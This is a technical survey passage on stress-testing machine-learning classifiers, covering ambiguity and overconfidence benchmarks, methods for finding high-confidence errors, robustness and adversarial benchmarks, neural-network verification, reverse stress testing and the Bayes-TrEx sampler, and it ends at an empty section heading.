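Suppose ten classifiers all give a picture 50% for "7". The average output has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each separate output, so none of it comes from disagreement. This suggests that the picture is ambiguous. Now suppose five classifiers give it 99% and five give it 1%. The average is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each separate output has 0.08 bits. The other 0.92 bits come from disagreement, which suggests that the classifiers haven't seen enough similar pictures. This comparison can fail if all the classifiers learned the same mistake from the same flawed data.

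Ambiguity also makes confidence a worse predictor of errors. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example of a question asking what mixing up the letters of a word is called, where both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are acceptable answers. They tested six measures of uncertainty on three sets of questions. Error rates rose strongly with uncertainty on unambiguous questions but changed much less on ambiguous ones.

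The same measures were poor at detecting ambiguity. On a question set with many ambiguous questions, their AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B were 0.54 or 0.55. The model's internal activations did better, at 0.71 to 0.73, so they contain some information about ambiguity that the model's confidence doesn't reflect. A tester who collects low-confidence inputs will therefore get a mixture of ambiguous questions and questions the model should have been able to answer.

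### Testing for overconfidence with ambiguous pictures

If a model should be unsure about an ambiguous input, testers can use such inputs to look for unjustified confidence. *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs*, by Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues, presents an image generator built for this purpose. It extends GASTeN, which aims for images near the decision boundary of a single classifier. An AmbiGAN instead aims for images that are ambiguous to 50 classifiers, which differ in design and were trained on separate parts of the data. Its training rewards images that look real and for which the classifiers' average output is close to 50%.

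Teixeira and colleagues made ambiguous pictures for three tasks: telling 8s from 9s, dresses from T-shirts, and chest X-rays with pneumonia from normal ones. They made three collections of 5,000 pictures for each task. They then tested two pre-trained image models, ConvNext and ViT, after adapting them to each task.

Their measure of overconfidence, hubris, compares the distribution of a model's outputs on these pictures with the ideal of 50% every time:

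hubris = 1 − exp(−KL(outputs | 50%) / KL(random outputs | 50%)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Hubris is 0 if every output is 50% and 1 if the model is totally overconfident. Outputs spread evenly between 0% and 100% would score 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.63. Strictly speaking, the divergence from a single fixed value is infinite, so any calculation needs an approximation, and the exact scores depend on which one.

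The average confidence on the ambiguous pictures is easier to interpret. It follows from the average distance of the outputs from 50%, which Teixeira and colleagues also report.

| Task | Model | Accuracy on real pictures | Hubris | Average confidence on ambiguous pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 | ConvNext | 99.95% | 0.97 | 98% |
| 8 or 9 | ViT | 99.07% | 0.89 | 89% |
| Dress or T-shirt | ConvNext | 98.30% | 0.96 | 98% |
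| Dress or T-shirt | ViT | 93.97% | 0.80 | 83% |
| Chest X-ray | ConvNext | 95.38% | 0.97 | 99% |
| Chest X-ray | ViT | 90.63% | 0.92 | 91% |

ConvNext was more accurate and more overconfident on all three tasks. Teixeira and colleagues suggest that ViT may be the more reliable choice where ambiguity matters, as in medical diagnosis. But ViT also made twice as many mistakes on real X-rays, and its 91% confidence on ambiguous ones was still high. Hubris has to be read together with accuracy, since a useless model that gave 50% for every picture would get a perfect score of 0. Two models are too few to show that greater accuracy generally brings more overconfidence.

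It is also unclear how much of the difference a simple correction would remove. Temperature scaling, for example, divides a model's raw scores by a constant chosen using separate data, which can make the probabilities less extreme without changing any of the answers.

Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of picture quality don't assess ambiguity, and that human labelling could check whether the X-rays are realistic and ambiguous. They also note that 50 classifiers may not represent all others. Averaging the classifiers' outputs can also make a picture seem ambiguous when it is clear to a person. If 25 classifiers were sure that a picture was an 8 and 25 were sure that it was a 9, the average would be 50%, and confidence in the right answer would count as hubris.

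### Finding high-confidence errors

A model's most damaging mistakes may be those that nobody thinks to check. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes this problem for a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the classifier is right about 95% of both kinds of page. A random sample would need about 20,000 pages to include one hate page that the classifier had missed, and it would also include about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged. Checking only low-confidence pages would be quicker, but would miss the errors that the classifier made with high confidence.

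Attenberg and colleagues paid online workers up to 50 cents to find such errors, with higher payments when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer. Workers saw the classifier's answer immediately, and other people checked the pages they submitted. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. The researchers therefore made finding missed hate speech a separate task.

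The hate speech classifier got 27% of the workers' submissions wrong, compared with 9% of the pages in a standard check, a random sample spread evenly over all confidence levels. A second classifier, which detected adult content, got 25% of the submissions and 16% of the standard check wrong. These comparisons favour the workers, because they could discard a page after seeing the classifier's answer and the percentages leave out discarded pages.

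A quarter of the errors the workers found were pages that the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors from the standard check were near the decision boundary. The researchers also trained a new model on the errors the workers found, and it classified further errors from the workers fairly well, which suggests that these errors followed patterns. The new model did poorly on errors from the standard check, so the two methods had found different weaknesses.

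Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the choice of what to check. In one experiment, they trained a classifier only on black dogs and on cats of other colours, so that it tended to label white dogs as cats. Their method starts with the inputs that a model has put in one class with more than 65% confidence, and sorts them into groups with similar features and similar confidence. It then treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts. At each step it picks the group with the highest value of

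average reward so far + √(2 ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of checks so far and *n* is the number in that group. A person labels one input from the group, and finding an error earns a reward. Suppose 10 checks in one group have found three errors and two checks in another have found one. If each error is worth 1, the values are about 1.0 and 2.1, so the method tries the second group again. The full version gives older results less weight as a group runs out of unchecked inputs.

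On the cat and dog pictures, this method earned more reward than random checks, checks of the least confident answers, or checks of the pictures least like the training data. It soon concentrated on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and checked few white cats. But the researchers had created the gap in the training data themselves, and the method assumes that errors cluster in groups that the available features can describe. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) combines human and automated searches. Its method, described in *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, learns simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions. Workers then try to find examples that contradict a rule.

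Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, object to counting every error above 65% confidence as a discovery. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets 30% of its answers at 70% confidence wrong. They therefore divide the number of errors found by the number one would expect:

discovery ratio = errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over the checked answers.

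If a tester checks 50 answers at 90% confidence, five should be wrong. Finding ten gives a ratio of 2.

Their own search uses the distance to the decision boundary. For each picture, an algorithm looks for a small change that switches the classifier's answer. The search then compares the size of that change with the typical size for pictures classified with the same confidence, and a person checks the pictures that needed unusually small changes. The classifier may have based its answers for these pictures on superficial features that are easy to disturb.

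Bennette and colleagues tested this on classifiers for cats and dogs, male and female faces, and shoes and other footwear, after correcting the classifiers' confidence with temperature scaling. For cats and dogs, the first 20 checks found four times as many errors as expected, and 50 checks found more than twice as many. Other methods, including that of Lakkaraju and colleagues, found about as many as expected. The first six errors were all dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which revealed the gap the researchers had left in the training data. Checking the least confident answers found more errors in total, but the distance method is better for finding errors that the confidence scores don't reveal.

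*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version that also works on data other than pictures. This version trains a neural network to imitate the model under test, then uses the imitation to work out which small changes will switch the answer. The discovery ratio was about 2 for a speech-sound classifier and close to 1 for a sentence classifier that showed little overconfidence. The researchers expect the imitation to work less well for data with many features.

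For language models, disagreement with a second model can help identify wrong answers that the first model gives with low uncertainty. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5% of answers with the least uncertainty by a model's own measure. Among these, disagreement between models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, but it can't reveal errors that all the models share.

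Retraining may fix only some of these errors. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024), people or GPT-3.5 described what might have caused a model's high-confidence errors and wrote new training examples to match. Retraining two smaller models, BERT and Llama 2, on these examples reduced such errors by an average of 19% (22% with GPT-3.5's examples and 16% with people's), while overall accuracy stayed similar.

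## How stress testing relates to robustness evaluation

A search for weak points produces a collection of inputs, while a robustness evaluation produces a score that people can compare across models. The two overlap because many robustness benchmarks use inputs picked or created because models were expected to get them wrong. "Robustness" refers to several measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

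### Six measures

Let *x* be an input, *y* its correct answer and ℓ(*x*, *y*) the model's loss on it. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. E[…] means the average over the data distribution. An ordinary test set estimates the average loss,

E[ℓ(*x*, *y*)].

The worst-group loss is the highest average loss of any group *g*:

max over *g* of E[ℓ(*x*, *y*) | *x* is in *g*].

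It ignores how common each group is, and somebody has to define the groups beforehand.

The mean loss over the worst few percent, which people in finance call conditional value at risk (CVaR), needs no groups. For a share α of the inputs, such as 5%, it is

E[ℓ(*x*, *y*) | the loss is among the largest α of all losses].

Adversarial robustness concerns the worst loss within a small distance of each input. If δ is an alteration and ε is the largest size allowed, the measure is

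E[max over all δ of size at most ε of ℓ(*x* + δ, *y*)].

An input counts as a failure if even one permitted alteration leads to a wrong answer.

Probabilistic robustness replaces the worst alteration with a random one, such as noise from a scanner:

P(the model's answer to *x* + δ is wrong), with δ drawn at random.

If one in a million alterations makes the model misclassify a picture, that picture counts as one failure in the adversarial measure but as a millionth of a failure in this measure.

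Reverse stress testing, a method from finance, produces a scenario instead of a loss. The tester decides how large a loss *u* would count as a failure, then finds

the *x* with the highest probability density among all *x* whose loss is at least *u*.

### One example, several answers

Suppose a classifier reads digits from five kinds of form.

| Kind of form | Share of use | Error rate | Errors per 10,000 digits |
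|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | 0% | 0 |
| Slanted | 25% | 1% | 25 |
| Faint | 10% | 5% | 50 |
| Smudged | 4% | 20% | 80 |
| Torn | 1% | 70% | 70 |
| All | 100% | 2.25% | 225 |

The average error is 2.25%, and the worst-group error is 70%, on torn forms. The worst 5% of inputs are the torn and smudged forms together, with an error rate of

(1% × 70% + 4% × 20%) / 5% = 30%.

Yet smudged forms cause the most errors. Halving their error rate would prevent 40 errors per 10,000 digits, compared with 35 for torn forms. Smudged forms are therefore the better place to start for reducing total errors, and torn forms for protecting the people who get the worst service.

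The 30% figure comes from ranking digits by the error rate of their kind. Ranking them instead by whether the model got each one wrong would put all 225 errors among the worst 500 digits, for an error rate of 45%, so anyone reporting this measure has to specify how they ranked the digits.

The result of a reverse stress test depends on what error rate counts as failure. With a threshold of 1%, the most likely kind of form that the model fails on is slanted forms. With a threshold of 10% it is smudged forms, and with 50% it is torn forms.

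The table contains no information about altered inputs, so it can't be used to calculate the two perturbation measures. A simple model shows how much these can differ. Suppose the gap between the raw scores for "7" and "1" is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, and every weight has the same size *w*. An attacker who can change each pixel by ε will push them all in the harmful direction, moving the gap by 784ε*w*. If each pixel instead goes up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel, and the standard deviation of the movement is √784 × ε*w* = 28ε*w*. For a picture with a gap of 392ε*w*, the attack succeeds easily. Random noise would have to move the gap by 14 standard deviations, which has a probability below 1 in 10⁴², so no feasible amount of random testing would find the alteration that the attacker can calculate directly.

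### Adversarial benchmarks

A typical attack computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change larger than ε, and repeats. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, some of which need access to the model's internals and others only to its outputs. A picture counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly after every attack. The score is an upper limit on the model's true adversarial accuracy, because an attack designed for a particular defence may succeed where a standard one fails. The organisers therefore also invite attacks of this kind.

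Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the leaderboard's results as of July 2026. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 allows a change of eight steps. These are the most robust models:

| Test set | Limit | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% |
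| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacks therefore turn about a fifth of the model's correct answers into wrong ones. The newest models on the leaderboard are from 2024, so current methods may be able to achieve better scores.

The scores also depend on how the benchmark measures the size of a change. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard with limits on the largest change to any value, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the sum of all the changes. It reports that using several limits exposed worst-case failures that a single limit had missed.

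### Corruption and distribution-shift benchmarks

Corruption benchmarks apply the same kinds of damage to every picture, without looking for the alteration that would hurt a particular model most. ImageNet-C, the best known, has 15 computer-generated corruptions, including noise, blur, weather effects and compression, each at five levels of severity. Testers usually compare the model's errors with those of a reference model. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that take both pictures and text, gives the formula for one corruption as

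corruption error = sum of the model's error rates over all severities / sum of the reference model's error rates.

The mean corruption error is the average of a model's corruption errors over all corruptions, and lower is better. It reflects accuracy on uncorrupted data as well as resistance to corruption. If corruption raises the reference model's error rate from 20% to 40% and a second model's from 10% to 30%, both lose 20 percentage points of accuracy, but the second model gets a corruption error of 75% (30/40).

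In *VLM-RobustBench*, Qwen3-VL-30B had corruption errors between 56% and 71% across corruption categories on MMBench, a fairly easy set of questions about pictures. On the harder MMMU-Pro, all models had corruption errors between 85% and 102%. The reference model answered only 31.2% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly with undamaged pictures, so even a model 10 points more accurate would have a corruption error of around 85%. The narrow range is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally robust.

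Distribution-shift benchmarks use images from different sources. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes ImageNet-A as 7,500 natural, unaltered photographs that standard ResNet models commonly misclassify. ImageNet-A is therefore a stress test built around the weak points of an older kind of model.

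*DINOv3* (2025) compares large vision models by training a simple classifier on top of each. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 81.6 | 71.9 | 33.0 |
| AIMv2 | 87.9 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 29.5 |
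| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |

EVA-CLIP and AIMv2 have the same ordinary accuracy. EVA-CLIP scores seven points higher on the difficult natural photographs, but AIMv2 does better on corrupted images, so neither model is more robust overall.

Models may score well on these benchmarks partly because they saw similar distortions in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that large web image collections already contain blur, noise and compression damage, so ImageNet-C no longer tests how models trained on them handle unfamiliar distortions. They made six more unusual distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers, and tested 58 models on 16 broad classes. Accuracy fell further than on ImageNet-C and varied more between models.

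Li and colleagues also checked that the distorted pictures were still recognisable. When they trained one model on the distortions, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so the pictures still contained enough information to classify that many of them correctly. In a laboratory test, 19 people viewed each picture for only 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or beat the best human on most distortions, although people did better on the strongest version of a distortion that turns the picture into bent vertical lines.

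In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of common image edits, including compression and changes in brightness. They measured how far each edit moved the model's internal description of a picture and found that the models were generally not robust. The edits also reduced accuracy on tasks that relied on those descriptions.

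In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on corruptions, artistic renditions, geometric masks and other visible changes. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correct answers that become wrong after the change. On average, this rate fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size and about 3 points with each tenfold increase in training data. But some models trained on carefully selected pictures were more robust than others trained on far more data.

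### What formal verification adds

A harmful alteration may exist even if an attack fails to find it. Formal verification tries to prove that none exists. A verification tool takes a network, a range of inputs and a required property, such as "the answer stays 7". It proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

The simplest way to prove a limit on a network's output is to calculate a range of possible values for each neuron. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons each copy it, and the network outputs the difference between them. The output is always 0, but tracking only the ranges gives −0.2 to 0.2, which is too wide to prove that the output stays below 0.15. Splitting the input range at 0.5 and repeating the calculation gives −0.1 to 0.1 for each half, which is narrow enough. Leading tools calculate tighter bounds, but they also split difficult cases,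 and the number of pieces can become unmanageable.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks trained to be easier to verify. A verification tool had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with alterations limited to 2/255. It proved that one network was right on 66.0% of the pictures under every permitted alteration and ran out of time on 6.6%, so the network's true adversarial accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a wider version of the network, it proved this for 60.3% of the pictures and ran out of time on 14.3%, which puts the true figure between 60.3% and 74.6%. Because the ranges overlap, either network could be the more robust.

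With a limit of 8/255, the best proved accuracy in these results was 35.5%, far below the 75.28% that the leading CIFAR-10 model achieves under attack. Most of that gap may come from comparing different networks, since developers of verifiable networks give up a lot of ordinary accuracy. The network with 35.5% proved accuracy classified only 57.2% of unaltered pictures correctly.

Verification is also useful for networks that don't classify pictures. One set of competition tasks uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons, and a proof can cover a whole range of flight conditions instead of only inputs close to one test case. Another task joins a generator to an MNIST classifier. The tools try to prove that the classifier is right on every slanted version of a digit that the generator can produce from a given range of codes. Slanting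 is a more natural change than pixel noise, but the proof covers it only as well as the generator imitates it.

Neural network verification is an active field. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. Eleven took part in 2026. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, but many of the others are simplified. The vision transformers, for example, have only two or three layers.

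Verification tools can have bugs too, so the organisers include problems with known answers, award 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for a wrong one. Rounding is harder to deal with. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their calculations, so results very close to a decision boundary can depend on the software that runs the network.

### Severe and plausible scenarios

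Banks' stress tests traditionally start from scenarios that experts pick by hand. Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, warns that these scenarios can miss dangerous combinations or concentrate on shocks too unlikely to inform decisions. Reverse stress testing instead starts from a loss and works back to its most likely cause.

Suppose a bank fails if two independent shocks add up to at least 6, and each shock follows a standard normal distribution. The density of a pair of shocks (*a*, *b*) is proportional to exp(−(*a*² + *b*²)/2). Two shocks of 3 are therefore e⁹, or about 8,100, times as likely as one shock of 6 and one of 0. The bank is most likely to fail when both shocks are fairly bad.

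That conclusion depends on the distribution. Under a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are much more common, the density is proportional to 1/((1 + *a*²)(1 + *b*²)). The single shock of 6 is then 2.7 times as likely as two shocks of 3. Gupta and Deo (2026), in *Simulating Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence*, study distributions with such heavy tails. They prove that a generator that misrepresents which risks become extreme together will give the wrong probability for some joint loss, even if it models each risk correctly on its own. Historical data contain few such losses, so this error is hard to detect. The search by Booth and colleagues for digits that are both ambiguous and likely raises the same problem, because it relies on a generator's estimate of what is likely.

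To make scenarios informative, Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) argue in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* that benchmarks should record what went wrong in each test and how severe it was. Their main example is Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021. Heating demand reached a record while power plants froze and sensors failed, and forecasting models with low average errors were unprepared for the combination. Adding independent noise to each measurement can't reproduce such an event, because its parts were connected and unfolded over time.

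Each test in their proposal has five parts: the altered history, the future values to forecast, the scenario's parameters, the rule for applying them, and a difficulty score. For example, a heat wave might raise electricity demand by 30% for three days while a fifth of the sensors fail. Testers would vary these numbers and report the error as

E[loss | scenario parameters],

which gives a curve of error against severity. Zhao and colleagues want the parameters to describe a cause that experts would recognise and to combine with one another. They also want benchmarks to cover both temporary events and lasting changes, in single series and in several connected ones.

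Zhao and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that models trained on enough data might learn to handle extreme events without special tests. They reply that future extremes can differ from past ones, and that a model may have memorised the famous cases. The second is that invented scenarios might be less realistic than historical ones. They reply that realism depends on preserving the structure of an event, and that there are too few real disasters to test on. The third is that developers might tune their models to the published parameters, which testers could counter by keeping some combinations secret.

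The reply about realism is the weakest, because somebody still has to show that an invented scenario has the right structure, and the proposal includes no experiments. If a heat wave continues into the forecast period, testers must also simulate the demand that would have followed, so the "correct" answer depends on another model. ImageNet-C already uses severity levels, but the proposal expresses severity in units that a grid operator can use, such as a percentage of demand. It doesn't require an estimate of how likely each scenario is, which a reverse stress test would provide.

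### Do robust models have few natural weak points?

Most evidence suggests that a model can withstand every small alteration and still have many weak points among natural inputs. Bunzel compared 30 adversarially robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture. The robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures, so they had more natural weak points. For the 41 CIFAR-10 models with an exact match, the average gap was 7.9 points.

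The size of the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models is uncertain, because Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from published sources with different training methods. The gap also varies, and one robust ImageNet model was 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, so robustness need not reduce accuracy.

Natural variation is also much larger than the changes in adversarial benchmarks. A bar through a 7 can turn a black pixel white, a change of 255 steps, while the usual CIFAR-10 limit is eight steps per pixel. Like ordinary accuracy, adversarial accuracy is an average over a test set, so it can be high even when the model fails on rare inputs such as crossed 7s.

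Training on altered pictures helps with some related changes. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on photographs partly covered by geometric masks. The models became better at handling masks with other structures, but not masks in new colours. These masks were plainly visible, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about small perturbations. The result fits with the weak correlations that D'Amour and colleagues found between different stress tests of language models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also cites a benchmark of 14 visual corruptions in which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated.

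### Are adversarial examples too artificial to matter?

Zhao and colleagues object that adversarial perturbations have no physical meaning. The calculation with 784 pixels supports part of this objection, since random noise would almost never produce the perturbation an attacker finds. A slight rotation or a change of lighting can also undo an attack that worked on a digital picture. For a forecasting system with trustworthy sensors, testing storms and broken equipment is probably a better use of time than testing adversarial perturbations.

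But the probability of an input arising by chance is irrelevant if an attacker chooses it. By 2004, spammers were adding innocent words to their messages to get past filters. Researchers at McAfee stuck a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed limit sign and fooled a camera system that Tesla formerly used into driving 50 mph over the limit. Attackers have no reason to limit themselves to changing each pixel by eight steps, and someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can simply remove the sign. A high score on a benchmark with tiny perturbations is therefore limited evidence of security.

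Small perturbations can also help find natural errors. For example, Bennette and colleagues used artificially altered pictures to find high-confidence errors on ordinary photographs.

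## Generating inputs on which a classifier is unsure

Stopping an adversarial attack partway can produce a picture on the decision boundary, but that picture would reveal little about how the classifier handles ordinary inputs. Researchers have therefore developed methods that also require the pictures to be plausible. The first methods worked on small images of digits, clothes and simple shapes. Later ones work on photographs but need more computation per picture.

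### Why changing pixels isn't enough

Suppose a classifier gives picture *x* a probability *f*(*x*) of being a "7". The direct method adjusts the pixels step by step, as an adversarial attack does, but aims to reduce the error (*f*(*x*) − 0.5)² until *f*(*x*) reaches 50%. That error does not depend on whether the picture looks like handwriting, so the picture may not stay plausible.

If the method starts from static, it ends with static to which the classifier assigns a probability of 50%. If it starts from a real 7, it can end with an image that leaves the classifier completely unsure but that a person still easily recognizes as a 7. In the simple model with 784 equally weighted pixels, a gap of 392ε*w* between a picture's raw scores closes once every pixel has moved by ε/2 in the direction that narrows it. If ε is eight steps of brightness out of 255, each pixel moves by only four steps.

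A classifier can be highly confident about an unrealistic picture. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes unrecognisable images, made by optimisation, to which an ImageNet classifier gave a median confidence of 88.11%. On real validation photographs, its median confidence was 60.3% overall and 86.7% when it was right. Because the classifier's output can't show whether a picture is realistic, a search needs separate information about which pictures are likely.

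### Sampling at a chosen confidence

Bayes-TrEx, the method of Booth and colleagues, gets this information from a data distribution. It draws pictures at random, but in proportion to how likely they are and how close the classifier's output is to a target *t*. The ideal version follows from Bayes' rule:

*p*(*x* | *f*(*x*) = *t*) ∝ *p*(*x*) × *p*(*f*(*x*) = *t* | *x*).

The first factor on the right is the likelihood of the picture. The second is 1 if the classifier's output is exactly *t*, and 0 otherwise.

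Distributions like this are normally sampled with Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step, the simplest version proposes a small random change to the current picture. It accepts the change if the new picture is more probable. If the new picture is less probable, say a third as probable as the old one, it accepts the change a third of the time. In the long run, the sampler visits each region in proportion to its probability.

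This fails when the target is exact. Almost every picture gives an output at least slightly different from 50%, so almost every picture has a probability of zero, and a random step is very unlikely to land on one of the exceptions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more advanced sampler, uses derivatives to move towards more probable pictures. But where the probability is zero everywhere nearby, the derivative is zero too, so it doesn't indicate which direction to move in.

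Booth and colleagues solve this by widening the target. They imagine a noisy reading *u* of the classifier's output, which follows a normal distribution with mean *f*(*x*) and standard deviation σ, and ask which pictures could have produced a reading of exactly *t*. The probability becomes

*p*(*x* | *u* = *t*) ∝ *p*(*x*) × exp(−(*f*(*x*) − *t*)² / (2σ²)).

They set σ to 0.05. With a target of 50%, the second factor is 1 for an output of 50%, 0.61 for 55%, 0.14 for 60% and about 10⁻¹⁴ for 90%. Even a picture that the classifier is confident about now has a tiny positive probability, which rises as the output approaches 50%, so the sampler has a gradient to follow. A smaller σ brings the samples closer to the exact target but makes sampling harder. A very large σ would reproduce the data distribution.

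To generate inputs on which a ten-digit classifier is split between two digits, such as "7" and "1", Bayes-TrEx sets targets for two quantities. The first is the difference between the two digits' probabilities, with a target of 0. The second is the smaller of those two probabilities minus the largest probability of any other digit, with a target of 0.5. The second target is needed because a classifier that gives 10% to every digit also meets the first target, but its second quantity is 0.

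Nobody has a formula for *p*(*x*), the likelihood of a handwritten digit. Booth and colleagues therefore move the search to the latent space of a generator *g*, which turns a code *z* into a picture *g*(*z*). The codes follow a standard normal distribution by design, so their likelihood is easy to calculate:

*p*(*z* | *u* = *t*) ∝ exp(−‖*z*‖²/2) × exp(−(*f*(*g*(*z*)) − *t*)² / (2σ²)),

where ‖*z*‖ is the distance of the code from the centre of the latent space. Suppose code A is 3 units from the centre and gives an output of exactly 50%, while code B is 1 unit away and gives 60%. A's weight is e^(−4.5) and B's is e^(−0.5) × e^(−2) = e^(−2.5), so B has e², or about 7.4, times the weight of A. The simple sampler would always accept a proposed move from A to B, and would accept the reverse move about 14% of the time. It would thus prefer a fairly ambiguous, typical digit to a perfectly ambiguous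 but unusual one.

Each sampling step for MNIST took 1.18 seconds on an ordinary graphics card of the time, so a run of 2,000 steps took about 39 minutes. For CLEVR, the set of computer-drawn scenes, the codes were the positions, colours and other properties of the objects. This required no learned generator, but each step took 3.75 seconds because the computer had to draw the scene. Booth and colleagues used a rule of thumb to decide when to stop, since no test reliably shows that such a sampler has run long enough.

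### How the samples compared with test sets

Booth and colleagues counted a test picture as ambiguous if the classifier gave each of two classes a probability between 40% and 60%. They found 12 among MNIST's 10,000 test pictures, covering 10 of the 45 possible pairs of digits. Bayes-TrEx found ambiguous pictures for 38 pairs. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format, the test set had 162 ambiguous pictures covering 12 pairs, and Bayes-TrEx found them for 28 pairs.

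The comparison is a little unequal, because a sampler that can spend half an hour on each pair should cover more pairs than a fixed collection. It still shows that a tester who wants to examine the boundary between two particular digits will often find nothing in the test set. Some of the remaining pairs may have no plausible pictures between them. Booth and colleagues found none between 0 and 7, for example. They did find pictures for which the classifier spread its confidence evenly across all ten digits, but these were very blurry.

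A series of targets can also show what changes the classifier's answer. Booth and colleagues moved the target from full confidence in "8" to full confidence in "9" in steps of ten percentage points, and the lower loop of the digit generally shrank into a stroke. In a similar series between T-shirts and trousers, two legs appeared even in pictures that the classifier labelled "T-shirt" with 90% confidence.

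Most of the ambiguous digits came from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generator that learns to compress pictures into codes and rebuild them, and that tends to make blurry pictures. Booth and colleagues also tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), which makes sharper pictures, but rarely found ambiguous ones with it. Either the sampler couldn't move efficiently through the GAN's latent space, or the classifier was seldom unsure about sharp digits.

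To find out, they trained another classifier to split its probability evenly between the correct digit and the next one up, so that it gave a 0 half "0" and half "1". With the same GAN, sampling then worked for all ten such pairs. They concluded that the sampler worked and that classifiers are seldom unsure about sharp digits. But the experiment made the sampler's job much easier, because every ordinary 0 was now a valid answer. With a normal classifier, the sampler has to find a narrow region between two digits, and it could have done well in the experiment and still be bad at that.

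### Asking for confident answers instead

Bayes-TrEx can also target 100% confidence instead of 50%, which finds high-confidence errors if the data distribution contains no examples of the target class. Booth and colleagues trained a GAN on every digit except 1, then sampled pictures that the classifier labeled as 1s with high confidence, some of which were thin 8s. On Fashion-MNIST, the same procedure produced chunky shoes that the classifier labeled as bags.

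Booth and colleagues also used high-confidence samples to compare two classifiers trained on labelled photographs of house numbers. One had also trained on unlabelled MNIST pictures to adapt to MNIST's style of digit. This adapted classifier was more accurate on MNIST, at 71% compared with 61%. They then sampled digits for each classifier on which it was almost certain, and labelled ten per class by hand. The adapted classifier was right on 72% of its samples and the other on 80%.

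They conclude that adaptation made the classifier more overconfident. That may be right, but with 100 pictures per classifier, a gap of eight points or more would arise by chance almost one time in five. The pictures within a class also resembled each other, so the effective sample is smaller than 100. In one set, for example, all the pictures that the adapted classifier was sure were 1s were really 0s. There is stronger evidence that both classifiers were badly overconfident, since their near-certain answers were wrong 20% and 28% of the time.

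Booth and colleagues say Bayes-TrEx is limited to latent spaces with few dimensions. Its sampler also can't find inputs that the generator never produces, such as a particular style of 7.

### Training a generator to aim for the boundary

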